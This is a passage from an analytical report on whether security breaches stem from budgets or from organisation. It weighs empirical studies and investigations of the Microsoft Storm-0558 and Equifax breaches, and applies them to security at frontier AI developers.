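| Power to stop work | Whether security staff can delay a training run or a launch, and who can overrule them | Where they lack this power, companies go ahead with known weaknesses and attackers use some of them |
| Who bears the cost of failure | Whether the people who choose speed over security lose anything after a breach | Security is weakest where losses fall on customers, the public or another department |
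| Standing access | How many people, programs and models can reach sensitive systems at any time | One stolen password or disloyal employee does more damage where more access is always on |
| Control over vendors | Whether the company sets standards for suppliers, inspects them and can cut them off | Attackers reach well-defended companies through weaker suppliers |
| Age and complexity of systems | Old software, forgotten machines and connections that nobody planned | Breaches often start in systems that few people understand or remember |
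| Where alarms go | Whether a warning reaches someone who can act, and how the company treats whoever raised it | Investigators find that somebody had noticed the danger beforehand |
| Pace of change | Whether staff, products and data centres grow faster than anyone can check them | Breaches cluster around launches, mergers and rapid growth |

Investigators who find one of these faults after a breach could probably find one at almost any company, including many that nobody has broken into. Vaughan warns of a similar bias at NASA, where people looking back noticed the reforms that failed after *Challenger* but not the mistakes that other reforms prevented. A fairer test would measure the factors before a breach, or compare rich and poor companies that have the same faults. If the rich companies are much safer despite having equally loose access and weak vendors, the organisational view is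 wrong.

### The charge against AI developers

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher whose widely read essay on the future of AI became the investment thesis for a hedge fund (Fortune, 2025). One section, *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), accuses the leading developers of treating security "as an afterthought". He wrote that thousands of people across those companies had access to the most important research secrets, although probably only dozens at any one company needed the details of a given breakthrough. He added that the companies did almost no background checks, kept secrets on online services that were easy to hack, and put commercial interests first whenever security required a hard choice.

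Aschenbrenner did not blame weak security on a shortage of money. He thought Google DeepMind perhaps had the best security of any AI developer, thanks to Google's infrastructure, but noted that its own safety framework put it at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. He contrasted this with quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though people had told him that an hour's conversation would be enough to give away a firm's advantage. Trading firms can be very rich too, so the example is better evidence that a company can protect such secrets than that it can do so cheaply.

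He saw competition as part of the problem. A developer that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown to improve security may fall behind its rivals, even if the country would be better off with every developer accepting it. This is Anderson's incentive problem, with the harm falling on the whole country.

Aschenbrenner's own dismissal is an example of what can happen to people who raise security concerns. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he says he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient". A few weeks later, after a major incident, he sent it to a couple of board members and then received a formal warning from human resources. OpenAI fired him months later over a document he had shared with outside researchers, but he says the company told him the memo was a major reason.

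OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that raising them "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprinted *New York Times* story. CryptoSlate published a fuller version of her reply, in which she also disputed his description of OpenAI's security and said the company had dealt with the early 2023 intrusion and told its board about it before he joined. Either Aschenbrenner was describing a different incident or the two accounts conflict. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the *Times* that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". His answer was about spending, but much of Aschenbrenner's complaint was about access and priorities. OpenAI had also made an organisational change by appointing Paul Nakasone,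 a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board and its new safety and security committee.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, also stresses competition. He complained that their published plans mostly stopped at about SL3 or SL4, even for very powerful models. SL5 would slow a company down, so none would adopt it alone. A company also couldn't wait until it needed SL5, because getting there in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. He wants developers to start preparing now, and to say publicly what level of security they would choose if they had no competitors. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people, is trying to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, according to *Security*, a talk by one of its leaders.

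Stein-Perlman also criticised a change that Anthropic made to its safety policy in May 2025, days before announcing that its ASL-3 security standard was in effect. After the change, the standard no longer required protection against insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. He presumed that the company had been unable to meet the earlier version. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would continue to improve its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

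The exception led to a dispute about vendors. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, took up a point that Stein-Perlman had raised. Habryka argued that weights are no more secure than the data centres where they run, which in Anthropic's case belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and he thought that such a team at one of these companies could extract the weights if a senior executive supported it. He estimated a roughly 6 per cent chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

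Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. His colleague Holden Karnofsky said that the policy did not cover the threat, because people at a partner company with authorised access counted as insiders. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners. Habryka thought that this reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that most people who met the definition worked at Anthropic. Outsiders could not tell from the policy how many people it exempted. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief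 executive.

### The reply that organisation costs money

People who favour the budget view can answer that most of the seven factors cost money to fix. A company has to pay engineers to replace old systems and staff to review access and inspect vendors. If the security team stops a training run, expensive chips sit idle. Leveson and colleagues concede that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, and a rich company can better afford the inefficiency.

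Vaughan's account of NASA supports this reply. Funding rose after *Challenger* and then fell, and NASA cut its safety staff again and left more of the work to contractors. The board that investigated *Columbia* held the White House and Congress partly responsible because their decisions had strained NASA's resources and schedule. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) combines the two views. It blames incentives that favour inaction and says that companies must design controls their staff can tolerate, but it also urges AI companies and the people they have made rich to fund research into better security.

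But some of these changes cost little. A chief executive can sign a memo giving the security team the power to delay a launch, and removing access that nobody uses may take an afternoon. The company mostly gives up speed, and managers give up some freedom to decide.

Spending can also create new weaknesses. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* is by a staff member at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The author guesses that a list of the outside software a frontier developer's researchers use would be longer than the article, and that independent developers maintain many of the items in their spare time. A rich company could pay its own engineers to write replacements. But new tools have had few users to find their flaws, and every engineer the company hires is another person who could plant one. The author also thinks a strong security culture takes a long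 time to build, especially at a company that did not start with one.

The two views therefore disagree about why these faults persist. If the obstacle is a lack of money, the richest developers should already have fixed most of them, and start-ups should have far more. If the obstacle is incentives and authority, even companies that can spend billions on security will still have forgotten servers, vendors with weak security and warnings that nobody acts on.

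## Whether firms that spend more on security are breached less

In raw data from other industries, firms with more security often suffer more breaches. In *SoK*, a 2021 review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme call this a spurious result of simple statistics, which can even make installing software updates look dangerous. Security helps explain which firms are breached once researchers account for the threat each firm faces and how much it exposes to attackers, especially if they measure security in several ways.

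Few studies test whether firms that spend more on security are breached less, partly because companies have long considered data on their defences, incidents and losses too sensitive to share, as Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues point out in *Mind the Gap*. Researchers also seldom know how much a company spends on security. Most count the security products it owns or the precautions it reports, so they test the effect of spending only indirectly.

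### How spending can appear to cause breaches

Suppose there are 10,000 small firms and 10,000 large ones (all numbers in this example are invented). Most of the large firms spend heavily on security and most of the small ones do not. Heavy spending halves a firm's chance of being breached in a given year, whatever its size, but at the same level of spending, a large firm is five times as likely to be breached as a small one. Heavy spenders notice 90 per cent of their breaches, compared with 50 per cent for light spenders.

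| Firms | Number | Actual breaches | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, light spending | 9,000 | 360 (4%) | 180 (2%) |
| Small, heavy spending | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Large, light spending | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Large, heavy spending | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 810 (9%) |
| All light spenders | 10,000 | 560 (5.6%) | 280 (2.8%) |
| All heavy spenders | 10,000 | 920 (9.2%) | 828 (8.3%) |

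Comparing firms of the same size shows the true benefit of security spending in the actual breaches. The benefit almost disappears in the known breaches, because heavy spenders detect a larger share of their breaches. The last two rows, which combine large and small firms, make security spending look harmful when read alone.

Timing can also mislead researchers. A company that triples its security budget the month after a break-in will appear in that year's figures as a heavy spender that was breached.

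Real companies show signs of both the size effect and the timing effect. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, studied American listed companies that had lost personal information to outside hackers. Their sample, as they presented it in 2020, has 307 attacks on 224 companies between 2005 and 2017. The victims tended to be larger, more profitable and more highly valued than other companies, and were less often short of money. After an attack that exposed personal financial information, the victim's board became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor company-wide risk, compared with the boards of similar companies that had not been attacked. A researcher who compared the companies a year later would therefore find better oversight at those that had been breached.

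### What hospitals bought, and when

Much of the evidence comes from American hospitals, which have to disclose breaches and whose technology an industry database records in detail. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, matched that database with public reports of 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013, using a sample that grew to 5,882 hospitals. They suspected that some hospitals adopted technology symbolically, to look respectable to regulators and the press, while others adopted it substantively, building it into their daily work.

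Nobody could observe directly which hospitals were which. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that assumes two hidden groups and sorts hospitals between them by how their chance of a breach changed over time. In one group the chance stayed fairly flat after 2006, and in the other it climbed steeply. They then looked at what kind of hospital tended to be in the climbing group. Its members were more often for-profit, faith-based, older, smaller and slower to take up unusual technology, mostly as the researchers had predicted for symbolic adopters. (They had expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters too, but found the opposite.)

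Across all the hospitals, those with more security products were more likely to be breached, which was also the opposite of what the researchers expected. In the climbing group, the chance of a breach rose faster at hospitals with more products. In the flat group, hospitals with more products started with a higher chance of a breach, but the difference did not grow significantly. Angst and colleagues concluded that whether security investments work depends on the hospital's circumstances.

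This study fits the organisational view best, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The model assigned hospitals to the climbing group because of their breaches, so that group was bound to have more of them. By 2013 the group's estimated yearly chance of a breach was 38 percentage points above the other group's, yet only 2 per cent of all hospitals had a breach that year. If the model is right, the group can contain little more than one hospital in twenty.

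The measurements are also rough. Angst and colleagues measured investment by counting up to ten technologies at each hospital and averaging the count over the whole period, with antivirus software counting as much as an intrusion detection system. The average includes anything a hospital bought after a breach, although they got much the same results when they compared purchases and breaches from different years. They used a hospital's size to predict its group, but apparently did not adjust for size when linking technologies to breaches, so larger hospitals may have had more of both. They also counted a breach at a hospital chain as a breach at every hospital in it, which gave them 515 hospitals with a breach for 2005 to 2010. Kwon and Johnson, who used the same sources without that rule in an earlier study, counted 234.

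Kwon and Johnson studied 2,386 hospitals to see whether it matters when a hospital invests in security. Johnson reports in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that hospitals that invested before a breach had lower failure rates than those that invested in response to one, and that early investment was more cost-effective. According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, the study used data from 2005 to 2009 and a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a hospital's risk of a breach at each moment depends on what it has done up to then, so it accounts for the order of events.

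This deals with the timing problem better than a nine-year average does. But a hospital that buys protection before anything has gone wrong probably has attentive managers, who may also train staff and remove old accounts, and the model could attribute the benefits of that work to the purchase. In *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (2014), Kwon and Johnson also found that early investment helped less when it was a response to outside pressure than when it was voluntary, as one would expect if part of the benefit comes from the managers.

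### Precautions at Israeli firms, and spending at banks

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, tackles the timing problem in a different way, using a compulsory survey by Israel's statistics bureau and its national cyber agency. Of the 2,500 firms surveyed, 81 per cent replied. The paper analyses the 993 firms that knew of a set of security instructions the agency had published in June 2017. The survey asked these firms which of 20 precautions they used and whether they had had to handle an attack in the past twelve months, a period that began no earlier than 2019.

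In a simple comparison that adjusted for firm size, industry and internet use, each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident. To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which here meant something that would lead a firm to take more precautions before the attacks in question. They chose whether the firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 instructions. A simplified version of the calculation shows how this works. Firms that said they had implemented the instructions used 15.8 precautions on average, and 42 per cent of them had an incident. The others used 14.7, and 49 per cent had an incident. If the extra 1.1 precautions explain the whole seven-point difference, each one lowers the chance of an incident by about 6.4 points.

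After adjusting for the firms' other characteristics, Gandal and colleagues put the figure at 4.7 points. For large firms with high revenue that sell online and use cloud services, they estimate that having 18 of the precautions instead of 13 cuts the chance of an incident from 81 to 58 per cent. Using all six basic precautions, which include strong passwords, prompt updates and encryption, cuts it from 80 to 42 per cent. Only 37 per cent of the firms used all six, although the researchers chose them partly because they are easy to put in place.

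These estimates are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 4.7-point figure runs from a reduction of about ten points to an increase of about one. "Incidents" also include failed attacks, and firms with good monitoring will notice more of those.

The method also assumes that firms which implemented the instructions were safer only because they took more precautions. Gandal and colleagues interpret implementation as a sign of vigilance, but a vigilant firm may also respond faster to alerts and be stricter about who gets access, and a count of precautions would capture neither. Part of the 4.7 points may therefore be due to how people ran the firm. Other errors would make precautions look less useful than they are. Vigilant firms probably detect more attacks, and some firms may have implemented the instructions because of an earlier attack. On balance, the study is good evidence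 that security effort makes firms safer, but it does not show how much of that effort requires spending.

Evidence from banks provides some support for large budgets. *The drivers of cyber risk* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) used a database of more than 100,000 cyber events across many industries. Financial firms faced more attacks than others but lost less on average, which the researchers attribute to proportionately higher spending on IT security. This is one of the few findings about the amount spent, but it concerns the cost of incidents, which a bank might reduce by limiting the damage after break-ins without preventing any. Supervisors also inspect banks, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of spending from that of inspection. Anderson's comparison of cash-machine fraud in four countries provides evidence against large budgets.

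### Who makes the decisions

Who is in charge of security may affect how often a firm is breached, regardless of how much it spends. The clearest test comes from universities, where departments often buy and run their own computers. Researchers at the University of Maryland followed 504 American institutions for four years, and those that made IT decisions centrally had fewer breaches, according to the university's business school (Maryland Smith, 2020). The benefit seemed larger at universities with a wide mix of systems and suppliers.

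This result is more credible because a central office probably finds and reports more breaches than scattered departments would, which should have made centralised universities look worse. The researchers also used an instrumental variable to deal with the timing problem, as Gandal and colleagues note. Still, a university that centralises may be better run in other respects.

*IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing*, an earlier version of the study by Liu, Huang and Lucas, also looked at universities that paid outside firms to handle their security. These universities had fewer breaches after the researchers corrected for the kind of university that chooses to outsource. An outside vendor may know more about security than its customer, though this is probably truer of a small college than of a company that can hire almost anyone it wants.

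Kamiya and colleagues found that listed companies had fewer successful attacks when their board had a risk committee. In the raw figures of an earlier version of their work, *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018), risk committees were more common at the companies that had been attacked, largely because financial firms often have such committees. The relationship reversed once the researchers adjusted for industry, size and other characteristics. The share of outside directors, the size of the board and whether the chief executive also chaired it did not predict attacks.

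A committee that meets a few times a year is unlikely to stop many hackers itself. It may instead be a sign that senior people ask about risk and that somebody below them has to have an answer. If so, a company that sets up a committee to please its investors should not expect the same benefit.

### What insurers have learned from claims

Insurers have better data than most academics because their customers report losses to get paid. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, and ranked security measures by how well they worked. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer whose research is among the 11 industry studies. Insurers have good reason to find out which measures work, since they pay when those measures fail, but their published reports may also advertise their services.

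Reducing the attack surface, for example by switching off services nobody needs, ranked first among the measures. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that "hardened" their systems this way were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, and no other measure in the study scored above 2.92. Installing security fixes quickly ranked second. Coalition found that customers with one serious unfixed flaw were 33 per cent more likely to claim, and that those running software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times as likely.

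Both measures are mostly maintenance, which requires paid staff and an up-to-date list of machines, but also someone with the authority to switch off a machine that another team wants to keep.

The results for multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, are harder to interpret. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99 per cent, but Marsh found that it reduced claims less than any of the ten other measures tested. Woods and Seymour suggest that some protection is lost when a whole organisation adopts the measure and applies it inconsistently, or that Marsh's customers face more capable attackers. Marsh also tested each measure separately, which can produce spurious results. In another study, 69 per cent of ransomware victims who used multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, against 81 per cent of those who did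 not use it. Multi-factor authentication does not restore locked files, so the companies that used it were probably also more likely to keep good backups.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a security measure matters more than whether it has the measure. Angst and colleagues argued something similar about hospitals, but Woods and Seymour draw on a wider range of evidence. Their conclusion implies a limit on what anyone can learn from a questionnaire in which a company ticks a box for each measure.

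Size remains a strong predictor of security incidents whatever a company does. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue predicted claims better than anything else it measured. Among companies that host websites, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse, such as phishing pages on their servers. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent. Both findings are consistent with the argument that growth gives attackers more ways in, although abuse by a host's customers is different from a break-in at the host.

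### What carries over to AI developers

Most of these studies compare modest security with poor security. The average hospital had between one and five of the products that Angst and colleagues counted, and the Israeli estimates are for an increase from 13 common precautions to 18. A frontier developer probably has most of those precautions already. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a developer that spends $200 million is safer than one that spends $60 million, a range where the Gordon–Loeb model predicts smaller returns on each dollar.

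The breach data also cover different kinds of stolen information from the model weights and training methods that an AI developer might lose. Kamiya and colleagues left out attacks in which no personal information was lost, since notification laws did not oblige companies to disclose them, so a theft of weights or a training method would not have entered their data. Such a theft would not normally lead to an insurance claim either if the victim never noticed it. The share prices of companies that lost personal financial information fell by about 1.1 per cent over three days around the announcement, while the 0.2 per cent fall at other victims was too small to distinguish from chance. The sample was too small to be sure that the two kinds of theft affect share prices differently, but the figures give little reason to expect investors to punish a developer for losing something that belongs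 only to the developer.

The attackers also differ, because these data mostly describe companies facing ordinary criminals. In a study of Google accounts that Woods and Seymour cite, a login check tied to the user's device stopped 94 per cent of attacks that began with phishing but only 76 per cent of targeted ones, a failure rate four times as high. An intelligence service would presumably succeed more often still, and it can bribe an employee if it cannot get past the login check.

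The findings about maintenance and timing probably apply to AI developers, since they depend less on what the thief wants. An AI developer's research teams may set up their own clusters and tools much as university departments do, which makes central control and an accurate list of machines valuable. A developer that secures new data centres only after an incident does what the less successful hospitals did. Money helps a developer act early only if someone decides to spend it before a breach has justified the expense.

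A similar study of AI developers is not feasible for now. If well-organised developers had a 10 per cent chance of a serious breach each year and badly organised ones had a 20 per cent chance, a researcher would need about 200 company-years of data on each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Ten developers, five of each kind, would take 40 years to produce that much data, and each would have to report every breach. Detailed investigations of single breaches can provide some of the missing evidence, because they trace which weakness the attacker used and what the company had known about it.

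## What investigations found at well-funded organisations outside AI

After a very large breach, official investigators question staff, read internal documents and work out what happened day by day, so they can see things that survey researchers cannot. Inquiries into Microsoft and the credit bureau Equifax provide a rough test of the competing views. If security depends on budgets, the missing protection should turn out to have been expensive. If it depends on organisation, the protection should turn out to have been cheap or already paid for, but nobody had the authority or incentive to make it work.

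### The stolen key at Microsoft

In May 2023, hackers began reading email that Microsoft stores for governments and companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counts 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Investigators believe the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, has ties to the Chinese government. Microsoft cooperated fully with the board, a US body of officials and private experts.

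When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, which its other services accept instead of a password. The system signs each token with a secret number called a signing key. Anyone who has the key can make tokens for every account it covers, and Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

That key should have stopped working years earlier. Companies replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft had automated this on its identity system for businesses and governments, and intended to do the same on its older consumer system, where staff still replaced keys by hand. In 2021, after a major outage linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had planned to retire the 2016 key that March but postponed this, and it had no alarm to warn staff about old keys.

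The consumer key also should not have opened government mailboxes. Microsoft had responded to customers' requests by creating one place where their software could look up the current keys of both systems, but it did not properly update the code that distinguished the two kinds of key. Its email service therefore accepted passes signed with the consumer key for business and government accounts, and the hackers could have opened almost any account on the service worldwide.

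Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including a quantum computer and a disloyal employee, and by March 2024 it still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. It suspected an earlier break-in. In 2020 Microsoft had bought the company Affirmed Networks and given one of Affirmed's engineers access to the corporate network, without noticing that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. The hackers used the engineer's account to get into Microsoft's network between April and August 2021 and looked for information about its identity systems. If they took the key then, at least 20 months passed before its first known use, and replacing keys every month would have made it useless by that time.

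The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid for a premium licence that included a record of each time someone opened a mailbox, and its analysts had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual activity in those records. The alert had given false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have been innocent, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Few if any other victims had these records. The board also heard that few organisations analysed such records in detail, so the licence would have been little use without the analysts.

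An AI developer cannot count on its customers to notice a theft in this way. A forged pass works only on systems that accept Microsoft's logins, where its use can leave traces, but a thief can run stolen model weights on other machines.

The board identified many protections that would have prevented the attack, exposed it or limited the damage. The costs in this table are rough judgements based on the work each protection involves.

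| Missing protection | What it would have done | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm for old signing keys | Told staff that a key from 2016 still worked | Small |
| Automatic replacement of consumer keys | Disabled the stolen key long before 2023 | Moderate, since Microsoft already had the technology on its business system |
| A correct check on which system's key signed a token | Kept the hackers out of government and business mailboxes | Small, once someone had found the flaw |
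| A database of every token issued | Exposed forged tokens, because they would not be in it | Large |
| Separate keys for each customer | Limited what a single stolen key could open | Large |

The first two protections would probably have been enough, and Microsoft was rich enough to afford all five. A larger total budget would therefore have helped only if some of the extra money had gone to the consumer identity system. The board thought Microsoft had invested too little in security, but it attributed this to a culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management" and did not suggest that the company was short of money.

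The incentives resemble those that Anderson described. An outage embarrasses Microsoft immediately, whereas most of the harm from a stolen key falls on its customers. When Microsoft stopped replacing keys, it avoided outages but left its customers exposed to a risk from stolen keys that nobody could see.

The board gave seven reasons for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate, including a series of avoidable errors, failing to detect the theft on its own and allowing a compromised laptop onto its network. The most persuasive reason is that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, which shows that those protections were practical at the time. The board also cited a separate intrusion by hackers whom the US government links to Russian intelligence. Finally, it cited the importance of Microsoft's products, which justifies a higher standard but does not explain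 how the intrusions happened.

The board's list also includes Microsoft's slowness to correct an inaccurate public statement. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, and it told the board this in November. It corrected the public statement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Until then, customers had reason to think that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

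*CSRB Report on Microsoft*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calls the Cyber Safety Review Board's findings a "well-earned rebuke" and argues that the board gave Microsoft the benefit of the doubt.

### The missed patch at Equifax

Equifax collects financial records on most American adults and sells credit reports to lenders. In 2017, hackers stole personal information it held on 148 million people. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) summarises a 14-month investigation by the committee's Republican staff, who called the breach "entirely preventable". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also investigated.

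According to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a US government team issued a warning in early March about a flaw in Apache Struts, widely used open-source software for building websites. Equifax forwarded the warning to its system administrators, but the recipient list was out of date, so the warning never reached the people who should have installed the fix. Two days after the government's warning, intruders found the flaw on an Equifax website where people dispute errors in their credit reports. Equifax scanned its network for the flaw about a week after the warning and missed it.

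The theft began on 13 May. The attackers got from the website to a store of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them into 48 unrelated databases as well as the three connected to the site. They ran about 9,000 searches, far more than normal work would require, and no limit stopped them. They then copied the data out in small amounts through encrypted connections.

Equifax had already installed a device to inspect this kind of traffic. The device needed a valid digital certificate, a file that proves a system's identity, but the certificate had expired, so encrypted traffic passed through uninspected throughout the attack. GAO puts the expiry at about ten months before the breach, while the House investigators found that Equifax had left the certificate expired for 19 months. Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring parts of the business that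 it considered critical.

On 29 July, an administrator doing routine checks replaced the certificate. The device started inspecting traffic again, and the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion that had been going on for 76 days.

Equifax's former chief executive, Richard Smith, estimated in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-129* that the company had spent nearly $250 million on security over three years, or about 12 per cent of its IT budget. He cited an IBM benchmark of 10 to 14 per cent for financial companies and said that the problem was "not a matter of the dollars spent". Smith had a motive to say this, because a senator had just asked whether Equifax should have spent more on protecting data instead of paying him about $69 million. But GAO's account mostly supports him. Equifax had already bought the inspection device, and an up-to-date mailing list would have cost almost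 nothing.

However, spending more money could have limited the damage. The attackers might have reached far less data if Equifax had separated its databases from one another and replaced its old custom-built systems, both of which would have been expensive. The House investigators thought the company's aggressive growth had made its systems more complex and harder to secure.

The House investigation also criticised Equifax for having its head of security report to the chief legal officer instead of the head of IT. Crowell's *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach* describes the resulting "accountability gap" between the people responsible for security and the people who ran the computers. According to SANS's *The Congressional Report on Equifax Hack*, the split began about ten years before the breach, when the head of security and the head of IT could not get along. Both jobs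 later went to new people, but the company never undid the arrangement.

At NASA, safety staff depended too much on the people they were supposed to check. Equifax's security staff were more independent of the IT department, but they could not make sure that it carried out their instructions. A security team needs some independence from the people it oversees, and someone also needs the authority to make sure the work gets done.

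After the breach, Equifax added a company-wide security goal to the annual bonus criteria of 3,900 employees, and in 2018 it added nearly 1,000 IT and security staff. At an assumed $100,000 each, those staff would cost almost $100 million a year, more than the roughly $83 million a year Equifax had been spending on security. Not all of them worked on security, and a disgraced company may hire more people than it needs. Even so, the managers repairing the damage evidently thought that reorganising the existing staff would not be enough.

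### Google's redesign, and Microsoft's

Google is the best example of what a company can do when it has both money and the will to use it. In 2009, hackers broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies in Operation Aurora. They stole intellectual property from Google and got into some users' Gmail accounts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group behind the campaign looked for the code that runs login systems, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies keep their cryptographic keys. After the 2023 intrusion at Microsoft, Google's researchers linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the same group. Google and Microsoft were both very rich, and by 2023 both had had more than a decade's warning about what these attackers wanted.

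Google responded by rebuilding its identity system. Wherever possible, it now gives each login pass a unique number and records it in a database. A pass forged with a stolen key fails even if its signature is valid, because the database has no record of it. Google also automated key replacement where it could and shortened the life of passes it does not record.

Google also changed its internal network by adopting Zero Trust, in which being inside the network is no longer enough to get access to the company's systems. Employees prove who they are with a physical device as well as a password, so a stolen password alone does not let an intruder in. In a network like this, a compromised laptop from a newly acquired company should be able to reach much less.

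Google's overhaul must have taken a great deal of engineers' time, and a small company could hardly have afforded it, so Google's example gives the budget view some support. But Microsoft could have afforded it too, and the board found that all the other major cloud companies had worked to address the threat. At Amazon, for example, each signature authorises only one specific action, so a thief who intercepts a request cannot use it to do anything else. These rich companies differed in how urgently they had replaced old designs.

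Google acted after a breach, whereas Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals did better if they invested beforehand. Both findings can be true if Google treated the break-in as a reason to redesign its systems, while many hospitals just bought another product. The Google case is better evidence that a rich company can make such changes than that the changes have kept every attacker out, because Google itself described them to the board, and a good design does not prove that no state has got in since.

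Microsoft began its own repairs in June 2023 and within a few weeks had disabled the stolen key, corrected the flaw that let consumer keys open business accounts, and replaced its other signing keys with new ones from the safer business system. That November it announced the company-wide Secure Future Initiative, and it also changed its security leadership. The board recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for security records like those the State Department had used, and noted that Microsoft had charged for them until recently. It also wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a security plan with deadlines, hold senior managers to it, and consider postponing new features until security had substantially improved.

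The early evidence on whether the new programme worked was mixed. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed the Russian intrusion into its corporate email, and in March it added that the hackers had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. The programme was only two months old at the first disclosure, so the intrusion is weak evidence that it failed. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024) wrote a few weeks later that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to clear out old technology and improve its basic security. He had served on the board and had no obvious reason to flatter the company, but he was writing too early to judge what that effort achieved. Neither the intrusion nor his opinion shows whether Microsoft was harder to break into by 2026.

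To get better evidence, the board proposed that the US cybersecurity agency CISA check each year which of the recommended protections the major cloud companies had adopted. CISA would publish the results and name any company that refused to answer. This would measure defences directly, so a company would not look worse for detecting more intrusions.

### Why inquiries make causes look plain

Investigators rarely examine companies that had the same faults as a breached company but were not breached. Suppose a breach like the one at Equifax requires five faults at once, and 30 per cent of companies have each fault, independently of the others. All five would occur together at 0.24 per cent of companies and exactly four at 2.8 per cent, so for every company with all five there would be about twelve with four faults and no breach. An inquiry at the breached company would correctly find that fixing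 any one fault would have prevented the breach. Yet a company known to have one of the faults would have only a 0.8 per cent chance of having the other four, so a single fault would predict a breach poorly.

Hindsight also makes earlier decisions look worse. When Microsoft stopped replacing keys, the process had just been linked to a serious outage, and the theft of a key was only a possibility. Investigators who know which warning was real can easily forget how many others looked like it. Smith told the U.S. Senate that Equifax dealt with millions of suspicious potential attacks each year, and the State Department's analysts rated their own alert as only moderately serious.

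Investigators also depend on what the company can and will tell them. GAO did not independently check Equifax's security or its repairs, and relied heavily on the company's documents and officials. The board could explain how the hackers used Microsoft's key but not how they got it, because Microsoft had not kept the records that might have shown this.

Politics also affected the Equifax inquiry, though it shaped the proposed remedies more than the account of the breach. On the day the committee's Republican staff published their report, its Democratic staff and their colleagues on the Science Committee published *What the Next Congress Should Do to Prevent a Recurrence* (2018). They accepted that the investigation had confirmed earlier findings about the breach, but complained that it disregarded the reforms they wanted. Because the two sides were political opponents, their agreement makes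 the findings more credible, but it doesn't support either side's recommendations.

Finally, even when a breach was preventable, the attackers might still have tried other ways in. After Microsoft disabled the stolen key, it saw Storm-0558 turn almost immediately to phishing and other methods to get back into the same mailboxes. The fix took away the hackers' ability to open almost any account and forced them to trick their targets one at a time. Microsoft could have made this large improvement years earlier by replacing the old key.

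## Security failures at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Most of what outsiders know about security failures at AI developers comes from the companies, the people who gained access, and journalists. These accounts are less detailed than the official reports on Microsoft and Equifax, and only one of the cases below, a theft of trade secrets from Google, went through a criminal trial. Most of the accounts still show which protection was missing and roughly what it would have cost.

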